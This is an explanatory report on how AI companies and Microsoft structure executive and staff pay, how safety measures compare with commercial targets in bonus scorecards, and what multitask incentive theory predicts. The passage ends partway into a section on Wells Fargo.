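# Pay and scorecards at AI companies: weighing safety against commercial targets

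## What are the parts of a pay scheme?

AI developers pay their executives and staff with a mix of salary, bonuses and shares. Bonuses and shares are called variable pay because they depend on results or on the share price, so they mostly rise with commercial success. A company can also make part of this pay depend on safety and on conduct such as reporting bad news honestly. Banks and energy companies already do something similar.

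Suppose a product lead at an AI developer plans to launch a new model in late November. The lead's bonus depends on the year's revenue, which the launch would increase. In early November, the safety team asks for six more weeks to test whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. If the lead agrees, the launch slips into January, the revenue counts towards next year and this year's bonus shrinks. If the lead refuses and the model proves harmless, the lead gets the full bonus and skipping the test does no harm. If the model proves dangerous, most of the harm falls on people outside the company, perhaps long after the lead has spent the bonus. Even a decent person can be tempted to refuse, and a company makes many such decisions each year.

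### Salary, bonus and shares

Salary is the fixed part of pay and stays the same whether a launch goes well or badly. The annual bonus, usually cash, comes after the year's results are known. An equity award consists of shares, or rights to shares, which the employee usually earns by staying at the company for several years, a process called "vesting". Many technology companies add a "cliff", an initial period of service during which no shares vest. OpenAI dropped its six-month cliff, according to Jacobs in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*.

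An equity award rewards commercial success even without targets, because its value moves with the share price. Companies often add targets for top executives, so that the number of shares they receive depends on results over several years. In *What Companies Reward*, a study of US public companies for the research group The Conference Board, Hodgson and Jones found that these long-term plans are based almost entirely on shareholder returns and financial results. Companies are much more willing to put other kinds of measure into the annual bonus, but a safety measure used only there does not change the equity award.

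### How a scorecard turns results into money

Most large companies calculate executives' annual bonuses by formula. FW Cook's *2025 Top 250 Annual Incentive Plan Report* (2025), a pay consultancy's survey of the 250 largest companies in the S&P 500 share index, found that 93% do so. The formula works from a scorecard: a list of measures, each with a target and a weight. (FW Cook keeps the word "scorecard" for plans with more than three financial measures, but the wider sense is common.)

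A measure is what the company counts, such as revenue. The target is the result at which the measure pays 100% of its intended amount. Boards typically take it from the company's plan for the year, as Pearl Meyer's *Calibrating Incentives Effectively* explains. The threshold is a lower result, below which the measure pays nothing. The maximum is a higher result, above which the payment stops rising, and the payment at that point is the cap. A measure's weight is its share of the scorecard's total.

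Suppose the product lead has a salary of $300,000 and a target bonus of 20% of salary, or $60,000. The scorecard gives revenue a weight of 50%, operating profit 30%, and safety 20%, where the safety measure is the number of safety reviews that staff finish on schedule. The target is 18 reviews out of 20. Each measure gets a score, which is the percentage that its result earns, and the bonus is

target bonus × (weight₁ × score₁ + weight₂ × score₂ + weight₃ × score₃).

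The year ends with revenue and profit exactly on target and 18 reviews finished on time. Every score is 100%, so the bracket comes to 50% + 30% + 20% = 100%, and the lead receives $60,000, including $12,000 for safety.

Companies rarely hit their targets exactly, so the range around the target matters. The most common cap in FW Cook's survey is 200% of target, and the median chief executive received 120% of the target bonus for 2024. At the threshold, some companies start the scale from zero and others pay half the target amount. The median company sets its revenue threshold 6% below target and its maximum 5% above. Under a plan with those figures, a revenue swing equal to 11% of the target moves the revenue score from the bottom of the scale to the top, and a launch that slips by a few weeks could plausibly account for part of that swing.

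Safety is one of the non-financial measures, which also include conduct, compliance and quality. FW Cook found that companies give these measures together an average of 17% of the total weight. Hodgson and Jones report about 30% in the S&P 500 and 25% in the Russell 3000, a broader index. The findings conflict less than they seem to, because Hodgson and Jones looked only at companies that use both financial and non-financial measures and disclose the weights, while FW Cook's average includes companies that give non-financial measures no weight. Both found higher figures, around a third, in energy and utilities, where a bad accident can seriously damage the business.

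A real scorecard can be very short. Akamai, a US company that delivers and protects web traffic, bases half of its executives' 2026 bonus on revenue and half on "adjusted" operating income, then scales the result by a further factor. Adjusted income is profit after the company has left out certain items, and choosing those items takes judgement. Hodgson and Jones point out that a financial measure with many adjustments can be less rigorous than a clearly defined non-financial one. They also separate measures from discretion, which is the board's freedom to judge results or change a payment.

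### Changing the result afterwards

A company can still change the bonus after calculating the weighted sum, even years later. The main ways to do this have standard names. The examples again use the product lead's $60,000.

| Device | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Modifier | Scales the whole bonus up or down after the company has added the other scores | A factor of 0.9 for a poor safety year turns $60,000 into $54,000 |
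| Gate | Sets a minimum safety result without which the company pays no bonus, or no part of one | The team released a model without a required test, so the bonus is zero |
| Deferral | Delays part of an award for years, so that the company can still reduce it if harm comes to light | The lead gets $30,000 now and $30,000 in three years |
| Malus | Reduces or cancels an award that the company has not yet paid out | In the second year it emerges that the lead hid a test result, and the company cancels the second $30,000 |
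| Clawback | Takes back an award that the company has already paid | The company also demands the return of the first $30,000 |

An override is any rule or decision that reduces or cancels pay earned on financial results because of a poor non-financial result. Every gate is an override, but a modifier is one only when it lowers the bonus.

Modifiers vary in strength. FW Cook describes some that can change a bonus by no more than 10% and others that can eliminate it, so readers need to know a "safety modifier's" range to judge how much it matters. *Remuneration* (2025), from the UK's bank regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, distinguishes malus from clawback, two terms people often use interchangeably. Malus applies to money the employer still holds, while clawback means recovering money from someone who may have left the company. The same rules require banks to defer at least 40%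 of the first £660,000 of a senior risk-taker's variable pay, and 60% of anything above that, for four years or more. Clawback must remain possible for at least seven years.

### Where scorecards came from

In the 1950s a staff group at General Electric proposed judging each division on profitability and seven non-financial measures. One was "public responsibility", which covered legal and ethical behaviour. Another was the balance between short-range and long-range objectives. *Conceptual Foundations of the Balanced Scorecard* (Kaplan, 2010) recounts that the company never built the list into its division managers' incentives. Courts later convicted several General Electric units of price-fixing, and the units' managers blamed headquarters for pressing them to make short-term profits.

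Robert Kaplan, an accounting scholar at Harvard, and David Norton set out the lasting version of this idea, the "balanced scorecard", in a 1992 *Harvard Business Review* article. The scorecard kept financial results and added measures of customers, internal processes, and "learning and growth", roughly the skills and systems a company will need later. Kaplan and Norton had in mind companies whose value lay in things like staff knowledge and customer trust, which financial accounts record late or not at all. They were equally wary of dropping financial measures. At Analog Devices, a chip maker they studied, every quality measure on the company's scorecard had improved dramatically while the share price fell by nearly 70% in three years.

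The balanced scorecard was a tool for carrying out strategy, and pay was only one of its uses. The economist Michael Jensen objected that it gave managers "a scorecard which gives no score". Kaplan agrees with him as far as bonuses go, because a company that wants to base pay on several measures has to weight them. Someone therefore has to decide how much safety counts relative to revenue.

A second difference matters more for AI. Kaplan and Norton's scorecard usually includes outsiders' interests because they serve the company's strategy. Kaplan accepts that some owners want social goals for their own sake, but the standard version puts shareholder value at the top. The original tool was not built for a safety measure meant to protect the public even when this costs the company money.

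### What can count as a safety result in an AI company?

A factory can measure safety by counting injuries, but it is less obvious what an AI developer should count, and there are few examples elsewhere to copy. In *AI in Incentive Plans*, Haggerty reviewed the 2026 pay disclosures of about 2,500 US public companies and found only 58 that included AI in executive incentives in any form. Most of the 58 reward executives for adopting AI. A few mention governance, such as setting guidelines for the company's own use of AI.

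A scorecard could measure whether staff followed the company's safety framework, its published rules on which tests and safeguards it applies before developing or releasing stronger models. It could record whether the tests happened on time and whether the safeguards were in place before launch. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks as they stood in December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk without new safeguards. (These are unrelated to the threshold on a bonus scale.) Nine state conditions for halting a release, and eight state conditions for halting development. California's Senate Bill 53 already requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so a compliance bonus at those companies would partly reward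 staff for obeying the law.

Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations to find out whether a model has reached a capability threshold. These evaluations test whether the model could help cause severe harm, and their most common subjects are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials to measure how much the model helped novices with biological tasks, and also tested how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen. It is unclear what result should earn a bonus, because a high score means a more dangerous model but may also mean that the testers did their job well. The score alone also doesn't show whether the company responded properly. Many frameworks rely on qualitative judgement instead of scores, though METR names xAI and Magic as exceptions that lean heavily on numerical benchmarks.

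A more familiar measure is the number of incidents after release, such as cases in which criminals used the company's model for an attack or the model itself did damage while carrying out a task. Such counts are lagging indicators, which measure harm that has already happened, while leading indicators measure precautions, such as finished tests and working safeguards. The product lead's six-week test would count toward a leading indicator this year, but would affect a lagging one only if someone skipped the test and the model then did harm.

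The other measures depend on staff reporting honestly, which includes logging incidents and passing bad test results to the people deciding on a launch. A bonus that falls with every logged incident gives staff a reason to log fewer.

### Whose pay matters?

Executives set launch dates and budgets and decide how much time testing gets. Their pay is the easiest to study because US public companies must disclose how they pay their top officers. Research and product staff have less power individually, but they make the everyday choices about what to test, what to fix before release and what to mention to a superior. In banking, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects firms to identify as "material risk takers" all staff whose activities could expose the firm to a material level of risk, whatever their job title, and it tells them to check the top 0.3% of earners as well. A similar test at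 an AI company would probably include the product lead.

Risk evaluators are the people inside the company whose judgement on safety can delay or stop a model. The term comes from Scholl (2024), *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a short essay arguing that people who hold shares could lose money personally by warning of a risk. OpenAI advertised a senior AI-risk post, "Head of Preparedness", at $555,000 a year plus equity, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. The group has no clear boundary. It includes the specialists who run the tests and any executive who makes the final decision on a release, who may also have a revenue target.

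## What do AI companies pay their people for now?

At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the chief executive takes part in that final decision. Under the company's safety framework, he and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether a model's risk assessment is adequate and whether the plans based on it can go ahead, as Sharma explains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026). His pay became public on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document a US company publishes before first selling shares to the public.

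Microsoft, Meta and Tesla are already listed and disclose their top executives' pay every year. Readers can use such disclosures to estimate how much a delay like the product lead's six weeks of extra testing would cost the people who can approve it.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, received $17.96 million for 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). This included a salary of $654,167, restricted stock units worth $9.26 million (promises of shares that the company delivers once certain conditions are met) and stock options worth $4.03 million (rights to buy shares at a fixed price). The remaining $4.01 million was mostly personal security and the proceeds of a share buyback. His sister Daniela Amodei, the president, had the same salary and share awards. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, received $720,250, nearly all of it salary, but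 he had been given options on 14 million shares when he joined in 2024.

These items add up to the full amount for each of the three. None of them received an annual cash bonus for 2025, so there was no bonus that a safety measure in a scorecard could have changed. A safety condition could have affected their pay only through the shares.

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* (2026) reports that Anthropic intends its executives' equity to keep its leaders and align their incentives with long-term shareholder value. According to press accounts of the prospectus, the stock units depend on the executive staying with the company and the listing taking effect. Neither condition concerns safety, but news articles cover only a small part of a prospectus, so the awards may carry a safety condition that the articles don't mention.

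Anthropic also has a clawback policy, which applies after a financial restatement (a correction of its published accounts). Under that policy, an executive who hid a dangerous test result could keep their pay if the accounts were right.

Until Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, holders of these units could receive shares from them only if the listing went ahead, so they all had a reason to avoid anything that might delay it. The value of the awards now depends on whether the holder stays at the company and on the share price.

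Such awards have one advantage for safety over the product lead's revenue bonus, which is that they keep vesting when a launch is delayed. Sharma suggests that before approving a launch, a board should ask its finance chief how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customer commitments and compensation. At Anthropic, executives' units would still vest on the same dates, so the executives would lose money only through any fall in the share price that the delay caused.

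The units that Amodei received in June 2025 had no performance target, and their value rose from $9.26 million to about $30.3 million by the end of the year. In February 2026 he and his sister each received another 2.37 million units, worth about $42 million at the $17.66 price set for that month's options.

Their existing holdings are much larger. Each of the seven co-founders has a stake worth more than $20 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Amodei's entire package for 2025 was less than a thousandth of that. Founders who own enough shares can live off them and typically take little annual pay, according to Courtney Yu of Equilar, a firm that collects data on executive pay, in Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei made $18 million in 2025* (2026). Even if Anthropic made Amodei's whole yearly package conditional on safety,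 a 1% move in the share price would change the value of his stake by at least $200 million, more than ten times the package.

Owning shares gives a founder some reason for caution, because a disaster traced to Claude would presumably lower the share price sharply. But the price reflects only harm that costs Anthropic money. Legal experts told NPR that commercial demands on a public company could cloud its judgement about decisions that might lower the share price, such as holding back a risky model.

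#### The staff

Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, up from about 940 at the end of 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). Employees' stock units carry the same two conditions as the executives' units, and most take four years to earn. In June 2026 the company still had $23.7 billion of expense to record for these units, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026). That averages about $4.5 million for each of the 5,300 employees, though the real distribution is surely very uneven.

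NPR reports that the employees' combined equity is worth an estimated $232 billion. That averages about $44 million each if the figure excludes the founders' stakes, but at most about $17 million for each of the other employees if it includes them.

Staff could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first trading day, and eligible holders can sell another 35% after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026. These limits only delay sales and, unlike deferral with malus, don't let the company cancel any part of an award.

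#### The trust and the board

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a check on the company from outside this pay structure. The trust generally elects a majority of the directors, and its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The trust's chair receives a fixed annual fee. The trust can be dissolved if all seven co-founders agree and a majority of voting shareholders approve. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over whether to hold a model back for a few months of tests, the founders and employees could ally against the trust and neutralise its control rights. Employees' shareholdings make such an alliance more plausible, because a delay that lowered the share price would cost them money too.

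Anthropic director Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, would be well placed to propose adding a safety condition to the pay of Anthropic's executives. He chairs the board's compensation committee, according to Financial Express, and is one of the two members of its safety and risk committee named in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

### OpenAI, Meta and Tesla

OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee, according to press reports from around the end of 2025, including the NDTV Profit report that gave the salary for its Head of Preparedness. The average doesn't show how the money is distributed or what staff must do to earn it. Dropping the six-month vesting cliff may have helped safety slightly, because a new researcher who resigns over a launch after four months may now leave with some shares.

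In March 2026 Meta gave its executives options that depend on the share price as well as time. Parts of the award unlock at set prices, from $1,116.08 to $3,727.12. Each price works like a gate, except that the minimum result is commercial. An executive gets nothing from that part of the award until the shares reach the set price. A safety delay that keeps the shares just below that price therefore costs the executive more than it would under a time-based award.

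Tesla ties its chief executive's pay directly to deployment. The award that its shareholders approved for Elon Musk in November 2025 pays out in stages as the company reaches set market values and operating milestones. Some of the operating milestones concern AI products:

- 10 million active subscriptions to its driver-assistance software
- a million robotaxis in commercial operation
- a million robots delivered

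These milestones all count units sold or in use. A robotaxi with a poor safety record counts as much as one with a good record, as long as it stays on the road. Regulators could ban unsafe vehicles, so the robotaxi milestone is indirectly tied to safety. But the milestones are only part of the award's terms, and a company can also put safety conditions in the rules on forfeiting shares.

Musk's Tesla award is far larger than ordinary executive pay. The AFL-CIO, the US trade union federation, values it at $158 billion, according to Mint, while the average S&P 500 chief executive received $22.8 million. SpaceX, which Musk also runs, has promised him shares if its market value reaches $7.5 trillion and it puts a million people on Mars.

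Headline pay figures can also hide how much an executive's finances depend on the share price. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company Alphabet, had reported pay of $10.9 million for 2025, of which $8.8 million was for his personal security. His "compensation actually paid", another measure that US companies disclose, was $213.9 million, which includes changes in the value of shares he has not yet earned. The first figure leaves out nearly all of his financial interest in Alphabet's commercial success.

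### What other companies reward

Haggerty found 58 US companies that include AI in their executives' incentives. About seven of them (12%) use an explicit AI measure, 60% include AI in wider goals such as efficiency or new technology, and 28% consider it when they judge an executive's individual performance.

Most of the 58 reward AI adoption, which can conflict with caution about how to use AI. One industrial company replaced an environmental, social and governance (ESG) component in its annual bonus plan with a measure of AI adoption and use, weighted at roughly 5%. This is a single case with a small weight, but the company dropped a non-financial measure, and a safety measure would normally go in that part of a scorecard. A safety measure may therefore have to compete for space with one that rewards faster use of AI.

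Haggerty also warns that adoption measures can reward activity without results, such as when a company pays executives for rolling out tools that hardly anyone uses. Safety measures have the same weakness if they count finished reviews regardless of their quality.

A financial company, one of the few companies that reward AI governance, links its multi-year incentive plan to progress on AI governance, adoption and deployment.

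### Microsoft's experiment with security

Microsoft is the best-documented case of a large AI company that pays its executives partly for preventing harm. The harm is hacking, so the case is little help in working out how to measure whether an AI model is dangerous. But security work, like AI safety work, takes time and money away from new products, and much of the benefit goes to people outside the company.

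#### The breaches and the pledge

In mid-2023, hackers linked to China read email at the US State and Commerce departments and other organisations, using a stolen Microsoft signing key that let them pass as legitimate users. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that included industry experts, investigated and concluded in April 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture needed an overhaul. By then, hackers linked to Russia had also broken into the email accounts of some of Microsoft's senior leaders.

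Microsoft started a security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. In May 2024 it expanded the programme and pledged to base part of its senior leaders' pay on progress with security. From July 2024, the start of its 2025 fiscal year, security made up a third of each senior leader's individual evaluation. Microsoft also added a security item to every employee's performance review.

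#### The chief executive's smaller bonus

The new measure came too late for the bonus of Satya Nadella, the chief executive, for the fiscal year that ended in June 2024. His target was $7.5 million, or three times his salary. Financial results had a weight of 70% and "operational performance", which the board judges, had 30%. Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2024* (2024), the document it sent to shareholders before that year's annual meeting, gives a financial score of 138.08% and an operational score of 151.67%. The bonus was therefore

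$7.5 million × (70% × 138.08% + 30% × 151.67%) = $10.66 million.

Nadella asked the board to pay him less than the formula amount, to reflect his personal accountability for security. The board agreed and paid him $5.2 million.

This was an override, and it cost Nadella about $5.5 million. He still received $79.1 million in total for the year, according to Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?* (2026), so the reduction was between 6% and 7% of what he would otherwise have received.

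The scores are more troubling. In the year a government panel found Microsoft's security culture inadequate, the board scored Nadella well above target in all three operational categories, none of which was for security. It also credited him with "reaffirming security as the top priority above all else". The board reduced the result only because he asked it to.

The four other executives named in the proxy statement received the full amounts set by their scores. Three of them got about 146% of target, including Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who was credited with helping to develop the Secure Future Initiative. Perhaps none of the four deserved a reduction, but a company can't count on executives to volunteer for one.

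#### How much pay can security move?

A third of the individual evaluation sounds like a lot. For Nadella, that evaluation is the 30% of the bonus based on operational performance, so security has a weight of 10% in his bonus. For the other named executives, operational performance counts for half, which gives security a weight of 16.67%. The bonus is in turn a small part of their pay, because most of it comes in shares. Security's share of total target pay is

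security weight × target bonus ÷ (salary + target bonus + target share awards).

For Nadella this is 10% × $7.5 million ÷ ($2.5 million + $7.5 million + $50 million), or 1.25%. The table applies fiscal 2025 security weights to fiscal 2024 pay levels. "Target pay" is what each executive would receive if every result exactly met its target.

| Executive | Target pay | Target bonus | Part of bonus for security | Security's share of target pay |
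|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella, chief executive | $60.0 million | $7.5 million | $750,000 | 1.25% |
| Amy Hood, chief financial officer | $21.0 million | $2.5 million | $417,000 | 2.0% |
| Judson Althoff, chief commercial officer | $20.0 million | $2.4 million | $400,000 | 2.0% |
| Brad Smith, president | $19.0 million | $2.5 million | $417,000 | 2.2% |
| Christopher Young, head of business development | $10.1 million | $1.7 million | $283,000 | 2.8% |

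Each operational category can score up to 200%, so the difference between the worst and best possible security scores is $1.5 million for Nadella, or 2.5% of his target pay. The reduction he asked for in 2024 was more than three times that difference.

Commercial measures affect Microsoft executives' pay much more than security does. In fiscal 2025, growth in Xbox revenue had a weight of 15% in their performance share awards. On an award of $50 million, that is $7.5 million at target, ten times the amount for security. Microsoft then adjusts these awards according to how its shareholder returns over three years compare with those of the S&P 500. This adjustment can cut an award by a quarter or raise it by half, and it raised the awards that ended in June 2024 by half.

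The new security measure did not reduce the weight of the financial measures either. Revenue and operating profit still counted for 70% of Nadella's bonus and 50% of the other executives'. Microsoft made room for security by merging two operational categories, one for product and strategy and one for customers. In the same revision, it removed visits to its LinkedIn network from the measures for performance share awards, which left only measures of revenue growth.

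The table leaves out some ways security can affect an executive's pay. A serious breach could lower the share price or lead the board to grant fewer shares the following year, and the board can depart from the formula, as it did in 2024. A poor security score may also hurt an executive's reputation or chances of promotion. Even so, the formal incentive is small, and incentive theory gives reasons to think a small weight may do little when other measures pay much more.

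#### The first two years

Nadella's cash bonus was $9.56 million for fiscal 2025 (GeekWire, 2025), the first year the bonus formula included security. The financial score was 117%. Microsoft (2025) put his operational score at 151.67%, the same as the year before.

That average alone is a poor guide to how the board judged his work on security. The three categories were equally weighted, so their scores add up to 455%. If the maximum in each was still 200%, the security score could have been as low as 55%, with perfect scores in the other two. Readers therefore need the security score and the reasons for it to tell whether the measure had any effect. The average does show that adding security did not reduce Nadella's overall operational result.

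The measure also depends heavily on judgement. Microsoft said it was meant to assess what senior leaders contribute to the Secure Future Initiative. A leader could contribute a great deal in a year with a serious breach, or very little in a year without one, so the measure is closer to a leading indicator than to a count of incidents. It protects executives from losing pay through bad luck but gives the board room to be generous.

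Nadella's total pay for fiscal 2026 fell by about $6 million to $90.6 million, while his cash bonus rose to $10.3 million, according to Rediff. *Il calo di Xbox frena il compenso di Satya Nadella*, an article on the Italian gaming site Multiplayer.it, says that falling Xbox revenue held back his incentive pay and that Microsoft's other divisions met or beat their targets. His salary did not change and his cash bonus rose, so the drop in total pay came from his share awards. The reported value of those awards also depends on the share price and on accounting estimates, so Xbox may explain only part of the drop. Neither the total nor the bonus shows how he scored on security.

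#### Pay in the cloud division

In November 2026 Microsoft changed how it pays staff in Azure, its cloud computing division, which also provides AI services to other companies. The strongest performers will get extra stock awards, and managers will hold formal discussions with employees who fall below expectations. Arun Ulagaratchagan, who leads the division, writes in a memo quoted by Business Today that "competition has never been more intense".

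How this affects security depends on what managers count as strong performance. If the security item counts for a lot in each review, bigger awards will give the people who build Azure more reason to work on security. If managers mainly reward fast launches and sales, employees will stand to lose more pay by stopping to fix a flaw. The reasons given in the memo are competition and the way AI is changing work, which makes the second outcome more likely. Because these employees make many everyday decisions, the change could matter more than another percentage point in Nadella's bonus.

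#### What do later breaches show?

In July 2025, a year after the security measure took effect, attackers used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into hundreds of organisations that ran it on their own servers. Paying executives for security therefore did not stop serious breaches. Nadella's cash bonus for the fiscal year of the attacks was higher than the previous year's, so any penalty for them was too small to outweigh his other results.

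The breaches don't show that the scheme failed. Engineers wrote much of Microsoft's software long before July 2024, and a change in pay can't quickly remove existing flaws. The number of breaches also depends on how hard attackers try. Without the scheme, there might have been more breaches, or just as many. A year with few breaches would have been equally weak evidence that the scheme worked.

Microsoft also expanded the Secure Future Initiative, reorganised its priorities and came under pressure from the US government in the same few months as the change in pay, so even a clear improvement in security would be hard to credit to the bonuses. A fairer test would use a measure that staff control more directly, such as how long Microsoft takes to fix known flaws. One could compare that figure before and after July 2024, and against similar companies that did not change their executives' pay.

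## Why do commercial targets draw effort away from safety?

Satya Nadella's target pay for fiscal 2025 tied about ten times as much money to growth in Xbox revenue as to security, even though Microsoft's board had praised him for putting security above everything else. Steven Kerr, a management scholar, described this kind of mismatch in a 1975 article, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. Universities, for example, hope that professors will teach well but promote them mainly for research. Kerr partly blamed managers' preference for simple numerical standards, which favour work that is easy to see.

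A company could counter this by rewarding safety as well, but a small reward may achieve nothing, and the company can't pay for safety work it can't measure. A simple economic model shows when each problem arises.

### A worker with two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out the standard model of how rewarding one task draws effort away from others. One of its examples is a school that pays teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics expect teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and clear writing, which the test leaves out.

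Suppose the product lead divides effort between a commercial task, t₁, and a safety task, t₂. The company pays b₁ for each unit of measured commercial result and b₂ for each unit of measured safety result, and on average one unit of effort produces one unit of result. Effort also costs the lead something in time and tiredness:

cost = ½(t₁² + t₂²) + k × t₁ × t₂.

The squares mean that each extra unit of work on a task costs more than the one before. The number k, between 0 and 1, measures how much work on one task makes the other harder. At k = 0 the tasks don't compete at all, and near 1 they are almost interchangeable uses of the same hours. (This cost formula is a simplification, and Holmstrom and Milgrom also work with more general ones.)

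The lead chooses t₁ and t₂ to make pay minus cost as large as possible. At the best choice, one more unit of effort on either task earns exactly what it costs:

b₁ = t₁ + k × t₂

b₂ = t₂ + k × t₁

The first equation gives t₁ = b₁ − k × t₂. Putting this into the second gives b₂ = t₂ + k × b₁ − k² × t₂, and therefore

t₂ = (b₂ − k × b₁) ÷ (1 − k²).

Effort can't be negative, so when b₂ is smaller than k × b₁, the lead does no safety work (t₂ = 0). The table shows the result for k = 0.5 and b₁ = 1.

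| Safety pay, b₂ | Commercial effort, t₁ | Safety effort, t₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Safety pay of up to 0.5 produces no safety effort. The lead is already working hard on the launch, so even the first hour of safety work is tiring, and a small reward doesn't make up for it. Above 0.5, the lead starts to work on safety, but each extra unit of safety effort reduces commercial effort by half a unit. A board that raises safety pay from 0.5 to 0.8 should therefore expect to lose a fifth of the commercial effort.

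The product lead's scorecard gives safety a weight of 20% and the two financial measures a combined 80%. If an hour's work moves every score by the same amount, safety work pays a quarter as much per hour as commercial work. When k = 0.5, it would have to pay more than half as much before the lead did any for the money, so the safety weight would have to exceed k ÷ (1 + k), or one third.

That figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real value of k at an AI developer. Pay per hour of work also depends on how much an hour raises each score, not just on the weights. Staff can finish a safety review by working on it, whereas revenue depends heavily on customers and competitors. If an hour raises the safety score three times as much as the financial ones, a 20% weight is enough. Shares draw effort back towards commercial targets because they reward commercial success on top of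 the bonus.

Some work serves both safety and commercial targets. A good automated testing system, for instance, may help engineers find both dangerous behaviour and ordinary bugs. In that case k is negative, and pay tied to commercial targets increases safety effort. But the extra weeks of testing in November delay the launch however efficiently the lead works.

### When nobody can measure safety

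A company can increase safety effort by strengthening the incentive for safety (b₂) or weakening the incentive for commercial results (b₁). If it can't measure safety at all, it can only do the second. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder a task is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be for tasks that compete with it.

This depends on an assumption about people. If staff did only what they were paid for, lowering the commercial bonus would produce less commercial work and still no safety work. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume instead that people do some useful work without a specific reward, and may even enjoy it up to a point. In the formula, suppose the lead places a personal value v on each unit of safety work. With no safety pay, v takes the place of b₂:

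t₂ = (v − k × b₁) ÷ (1 − k²).

Let B₁ and B₂ be the value to the company of one unit of commercial and safety effort. If safety didn't matter, the best commercial pay rate would be B₁, leaving aside the lead's dislike of risk. But each extra unit of commercial effort that a higher bonus brings also removes k units of safety effort. As long as the lead still does some of both, the best rate is

b₁ = B₁ − k × B₂.

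With B₁ = B₂ = 1 and k = 0.5, the company should pay 0.5 instead of 1. If v is 0.6, this cut raises safety effort from 0.13 to 0.47, lowers commercial effort from 0.93 to 0.27, and increases the combined payoff to the company and the lead.

But if the lead cares less about safety, at v = 0.3, the two of them do better with the full commercial rate and no safety work, because cutting the rate would lose a lot of commercial effort and gain very little safety. So weaker commercial pay makes most sense at a company whose staff already care about safety, or where the safety work is valuable enough to justify a large commercial loss.

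Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that it can be best to pay no bonus at all, even for work that can be measured. In their example, a builder has to finish on time, which the client can measure, and work carefully, which the client can't. Time spent on one task is taken from the other, and the job is worthless without any careful work. The best contract is then a fixed fee, even if the builder doesn't mind risk, because any bonus for punctuality would draw all the builder's attention to the deadline. Under a fixed fee, the builder has no reason to favour either task and is willing to follow the client's wishes.

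Unlike this client, an AI developer can earn a great deal from a model that skipped a safety test, so the case for abolishing commercial bonuses is weaker than the case for reducing them. Still, in a survey of research on incentives, Prendergast (1999) similarly predicts from this line of work that explicit performance pay should be rare in complex jobs where people can easily shift effort between tasks. Anthropic's lack of cash bonuses for its top executives in 2025 fits that prediction, though their shareholdings still give them a very strong commercial incentive.

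Companies have tools besides pay. They can forbid a launch until a required test is complete, and Holmstrom and Milgrom see such restrictions as a substitute for bonuses where performance is hard to measure. They can also split the work, giving easily measured tasks to one person with a strong bonus and the rest to another with weaker incentives or a flat salary. An AI developer could separate sales from safety testing this way, but not completely, because the product lead still decides whether to wait for the testers.

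### Paying for the wrong measure

Even a company that pays well for safety may end up rewarding work that does little to improve it. The economist George Baker showed in 1992 how this happens when staff know more than their employer about which efforts matter. The product lead's safety score, for example, depends on finishing 18 of 20 reviews on schedule. The lead knows which two will be hardest and can skip them and still meet the target, though those two may well concern the most dangerous capabilities. In Baker's model, an employer should tie less pay to such a measure than standard theory suggests.

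*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by two properties. Distortion is the gap between what raises the measure and what the employer wants. Risk is the part of the result that staff don't control. A count of finished reviews has little risk but can be badly distorted. A count of catastrophes is much closer to what matters, but it will be zero in nearly every year, whether staff are careful or just lucky.

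Risk matters because most people dislike pay that depends on luck, so a company has to pay them extra to accept it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model with a single task, the best pay rate is

b = B ÷ (1 + r × σ²),

where r measures how much the worker dislikes risk and σ² how much the measure varies by chance. If both equal 1, the company should pay half of what the effort is worth. A noisy safety measure therefore justifies a low pay rate, but a low rate may be too small to draw any effort away from a strong commercial bonus. The company may then get more safety work by lowering the commercial bonus than by adding a safety one.

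*On the folly of hoping for A* (2008), a reply to Kerr, criticises later research for reducing reward systems to bonus plans and neglecting the other ways companies influence behaviour. On this view, a company may fail to get the right result even if it measures that result and pays for it.

### Wells Fargo

The US bank Wells Fargo shows how far a commercial target can distort behaviour. From 1998 it focused increasingly on selling more products to existing customers, and its managers set sales goals that many employees couldn't meet honestly. The bank said publicly that it started from what customers needed.

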